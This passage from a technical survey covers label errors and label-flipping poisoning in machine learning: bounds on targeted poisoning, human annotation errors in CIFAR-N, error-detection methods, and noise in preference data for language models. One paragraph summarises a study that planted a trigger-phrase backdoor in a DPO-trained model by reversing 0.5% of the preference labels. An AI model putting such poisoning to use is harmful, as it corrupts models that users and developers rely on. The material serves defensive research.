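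Certificates give the number of flips a special training method can withstand. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, instead study how vulnerable an existing dataset is. For a chosen test example, they look for the smallest number of labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and gives the example the attacker's class. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so they calculate bounds on it.

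The upper bound on the minimum number of labels the attacker must change comes from adding many copies of the test example, with the attacker's label, to the training set and training a classifier on the result. The bound is the number of original examples this classifier gets wrong, because changing those labels is enough. The lower bound comes from dividing the data into small parts, solving the problem exactly in each and adding up the answers. This total can't exceed the true minimum, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part.

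On 15 datasets, the upper bound averaged between about 1% and 32% of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The larger figures are partly due to linear classifiers fitting some of the data poorly, since the definition also counts training examples that the classifier would get wrong without any attack. The upper bound also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained, the classifier assigned the test example to the attacker's class in nearly every case on some datasets, but in only 17% of cases on the handwritten digits.

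A defender would want to rely on the lower bound, but it was usually very weak, averaging less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. On a dataset of 80,136 census records, it averaged 87 labels, compared with an upper bound of 2,542, and it was zero for about 85% of the test examples.

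## Label errors in real data

Ordinary datasets get their labels from paid annotators, web pages or automatic rules, and nobody knows the true class of most examples. A few datasets have both a trusted label and an independently collected one, so researchers can measure real errors and compare them with the symmetric and pair flipping models.

### Human errors on CIFAR images

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, the CIFAR training images with new labels from paid online workers. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, giving three "Random" label sets, each with about 18% of its labels wrong. The "Aggregate" set uses the majority vote, or a random choice among the three labels if they all differ, and has 9.0% wrong. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, and has 40.2% wrong. CIFAR-100N has one new label per image, and 40.2%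 of them are wrong.

The rates alone show that the errors are not independent draws. Suppose each worker errs on any image with the same probability, 17.7%, whatever the other two do. Simple counting then gives the error rates of the combined sets:

| Errors | Aggregate | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread over all wrong classes (symmetric) | 6.0% | 44% |
| Independent, always to the same wrong class (pair) | 8.3% | 44% |
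| Measured | 9.0% | 40.2% |

The workers' mistakes fell on fewer images than independent errors would, and outvoted the correct label more often, so they cluster on the same images. Some of this clustering could arise because some classes are harder to label than others, which a transition matrix can represent. To rule this out as the full explanation, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* compares different-looking images of the same class. Their flip probabilities differ by more than chance would explain, so the errors are instance-dependent.

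In the measured matrices, some errors are spread thinly over many classes, as in symmetric flipping, and others are concentrated on look-alikes, as in pair flipping. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N name another class in the same group of five related classes. That share would be 4% under symmetric flipping and 100% under Patrini and colleagues' flips within groups. A blend of about one third within-group flips and two thirds symmetric flips would match the 35%, but the errors between groups need not be random, since whales and sharks, for example, look alike but belong to different groups.

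### How losses rank on human labels

Hu and Ma trained the same networks on artificial and human labels, so their results show how the difference affects training. The table gives test accuracy, with about 40% of labels wrong in every column. BQF is one of their own asymmetric losses.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10N, Worst | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, asymmetric | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
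| Cross-entropy | 58.1% | 61.8% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.3% | 75.3% | 57.5% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 79.4% | 73.7% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 48.5% |
| BQF | 87.6% | 81.8% | 64.6% | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Human errors reduce an ordinary network's accuracy less than symmetric flips at the same rate do, by four points on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that many human errors fall on ambiguous images, which the network would sometimes get wrong anyway. With the robust losses on CIFAR-10, however, human errors reduce accuracy about six points more than symmetric flips do.

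On CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy gains 17 points over cross-entropy under symmetric flips, but only two on human labels and none under asymmetric flips. Its gain under symmetric flips is therefore a poor guide to its gain on human labels. BQF still gains ten points on human labels, less than half its gain under symmetric flips.

Other datasets show similar changes in rank. Animal-10N contains photographs of ten easily confused animals, with real annotation errors. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026), whose method weighs the recorded label and the network's prediction separately, reports 84.3% accuracy on this dataset, 2.9 points above the next best method. Several methods that lead on artificial noise do worse there, perhaps because their designers tuned them to artificial flips.

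### Confident learning

Most datasets have no second, trusted set of labels. Confident learning, a method by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimates the errors from the noisy labels alone:

1. Predict each part of the data with a network trained on the other parts, as in Chen and colleagues' filter.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
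3. If an example labelled "dog" has a probability for "cat" above the "cat" threshold, count it as a cat labelled "dog". If several classes pass their thresholds, use the most probable.
4. Turn the counts into an estimate of how often each true class occurs with each label, and flag the examples that probably carry the wrong one.

The class thresholds correct for a network being more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes class-conditional flips, but real errors violate this assumption.

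It still works fairly well where the true labels are known. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* tested it on 11 sets of labels with human or artificial errors. On average, 85% of the examples it flagged were really mislabelled, and the number it flagged was 93% of the true number of errors. The paper's own method uses the gradients of a single trained model. Of the examples this method flagged, 94% were mislabelled, but it found fewer errors, and the number it flagged was 74% of the true number. The errors it misses are mostly between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between groups of classes and only 28% of those within a group.

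A much simpler estimate of the error rate, the share of labels that differ from a network's predictions, also worked if training stopped early. After two epochs of fine-tuning on the "Worst" labels, a pretrained network's predictions differed from 39.5% of them, and 39.4% were wrong. After 40 epochs its predictions differed from only 0.6%, because it had memorised the rest. The early estimate fails at low error rates on hard data, since the same network's predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels on clean CIFAR-100.

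Carefully prepared datasets contain fewer errors than CIFAR-N. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the usual share of wrong labels in real datasets at roughly 5%, citing Northcutt and colleagues. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten popular test sets with confident learning and asked people to check the flagged examples. The checkers confirmed only about half of the flags, which still put the average error rate at 3.3% or more, with about 6% in both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

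Those figures cast doubt on the reference labels used in the other tests. Confident learning flagged 4.6% of the "clean" CIFAR-100 labels, and many of these may be real errors rather than false alarms. The CIFAR-N rates have the same weakness, because a worker counts as mistaken whenever their label differs from the original. Some fields have no reference labels at all. The chest X-ray dataset CheXpert takes its labels from radiologists' reports, which are sometimes ambiguous.

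### Clothing1M

Clothing1M contains photographs from shopping sites, sorted into 14 categories using the text around each picture. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports an estimated error rate of 38%. Many errors are between similar garments, such as knitwear and sweaters, so the noise transition matrix is closer to Patrini and colleagues' structured flips than to symmetric or pair flipping.

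Patrini and colleagues reached 69.8% accuracy there with forward correction, against 68.9% with cross-entropy. Feng and colleagues list newer results:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.0% |
| Forward correction | 69.8% |
| T-revision | 71.0% |
| Mixup | 71.3% |
| Dual-T | 71.5% |
| JEC (pretraining, mixup and forward correction) | 72.2% |
| DivideMix | 74.8% |
| FEC (the same with frozen features) | 61.9% |

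Forward correction's gain of about one point is weak evidence that it helps, because the cross-entropy baseline varies by as much between papers. Hu and Ma's baseline on the same dataset is 68.0%. Mixup, which uses no matrix, does better than forward correction. The robust losses in Hu and Ma's comparison all score between 68.3% and 70.0%, although the same losses are tens of points apart on artificial noise.

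A 38% error rate with flips between similar classes should favour a method that is given the matrix, as it did in the artificial tests. One plausible reason for the weak result is that a matrix averaged over a whole category describes few individual pictures accurately. For example, a seller's description is more likely to give the wrong label for an unusual sweater than for a typical one.

### A classifier that ignores the errors

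In 2024 Zhu and colleagues took the lead on most of CIFAR-N with a very simple method. They fitted a linear classifier to DINOv2 features, as in their test with symmetric flips, but used the human labels unchanged. They used no correction, selection or altered images, and tuned the classifier on noisy labels. The previous leader of the public ranking was ProMix, a selection method.

| Method | Aggregate | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
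|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier, ImageNet features | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 62.9% |

The linear classifier won five of the six comparisons and lost to ProMix on "Worst". With an older network's features (last row), the same classifier is about 10 points worse on CIFAR-10N and 20 points worse on CIFAR-100N. DINOv2 learned from a very large outside collection of images, so the result reflects better features as well as a better way of handling noise.

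The DINOv2 classifier reaches 99.3% on CIFAR-10 without label errors, so the "Worst" labels lower its accuracy by 3.5 points. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the labels carry no relative signal strength for at most 4% of images, which is close to this drop. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimate comes from the same features.

Training the whole network after fitting the linear classifier brings memorisation back. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a small version of DINOv2:

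| Training | Clean labels | Aggregate (9% wrong) | Random 1 (17%) | Worst (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| Then the whole network | 98.2% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 67.4% |

The simple method loses accuracy at high rates of instance-dependent flipping. When Zhu and colleagues added such flips artificially to CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.2% at a flip rate of 30%, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. With symmetric flips at 50%, it was 99.1%. Robust methods applied to the same features helped little with human errors: the best of four improved accuracy on "Worst" by one point, and none improved it on CIFAR-100N.

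Ignoring the noise has worked less well in later work on harder images. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) added artificial flips to ISIC2019, a skin-lesion photograph dataset with very unequal classes, and trained classifiers on fixed DINOv2 features. CUFIT, which keeps examples whose labels agree with another classifier's prediction, beat plain cross-entropy at flip rates of 20% and above, with a lead of 4.5 points at 20% symmetric flips. The top-ranked method differed between symmetric and asymmetric flips, and Co-teaching came last under asymmetric flips.

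Models with fixed features can also be less accurate than fully trained models even when the labels contain errors. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) tests models that map land from satellite and aerial images. Those with fixed features lost less accuracy to label errors, but they were less accurate to begin with. On one aerial dataset, they stayed 0.8 to 3.2 points behind fully trained models even with the errors.

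Pretraining helps smaller networks too, though less with human label errors than with heavy artificial noise. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pretraining on unlabelled images raised accuracy from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100N, which contains human label errors, and from 27% to 51% on CIFAR-10 at the highest artificial noise rate.

### Preference labels for language models

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model can learn from these marks to score answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1+e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's.

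With only two possible labels, symmetric and pair flipping are the same, with a single flip rate ε. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the recorded probability is ε + (1−2ε)p. Flip rates below 50% never reverse a preference, but they shrink the differences in score. With 20% flips, a true difference of 2 looks like a difference of 1, and no difference looks larger than 1.4.

People disagree about preferences often enough for label errors to matter. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If two people each flip the true preference independently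 at rate ε, they agree with probability (1−ε)² + ε², so these figures correspond to flip rates of about 16% and 25%.

That calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake. If 84% of people prefer the same answer, two people picked at random also agree 73% of the time, even if neither makes an error. Agreement rates alone therefore can't distinguish careless marking from differences of taste. A single flip rate also leaves out systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

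If ε is known, the two-class backward correction applies directly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use it for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let L be the ordinary loss, log(1+e^(−d)), with d now the marked answer's score minus the other's. Swapping the label raises this loss by exactly d, so the corrected loss simplifies to

L − d·ε/(1−2ε)

At a flip rate ε of 20%, the correction subtracts a third of d from the loss. Like other backward corrections, it gives the clean loss on average, but the corrected loss has no lower limit, so a large model can overfit the flipped preferences. The user must also supply ε, which can't be determined from agreement rates.

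In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately flipped preference labels. They found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can lower a model's win rate, the share of comparisons its answers win, by 30 percentage points.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip far fewer of them. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) added a trigger phrase to some prompts and reversed the preference labels so that the harmful answer was preferred. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant the trigger in a model trained with DPO, while training with a reward model required at least 4%. A flip rate of 0.5% leaves a diagonal margin of 0.99, so the single-rate model would predict almost no effect.

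### Confirmed attacks on deployed systems

There are very few published cases of label poisoning outside the laboratory. The clearest is from Gmail, whose spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attacks flip labels only in the spam row of the transition matrix, so neither symmetric nor pair flipping describes them, even though there are only two classes. Bursztein did not report how much accuracy the filter lost, if any.

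MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a less direct case from malware detection. McAfee researchers noticed an unusual surge of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. Someone had used a tool to produce altered copies of one file. Some copies could not run, but security products still classified them as the same ransomware. The attacker changed the files but did not label them, so this is not strictly label flipping, although a detector trained on the site's data would learn from wrong labels.

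Few attacks are known, which may be because attacks seldom happen or because companies seldom find or publish them. It is impossible to tell from a wrong label alone why it is wrong, and an attack that changes 0.5% of a dataset's labels is hard to detect among the 3% or more that are already wrong.

Honest mistakes are also a poor model of attacks. Diochnos treats poisoning and noise as separate problems because noise follows some fixed process, while an attacker can adapt. Oyen and colleagues found that the damage depends on where the flips fall, and an attacker can place them where they do the most harm. A good score on CIFAR-N shows that a method can handle ordinary annotation mistakes, but not how well it would handle flips chosen to defeat it.
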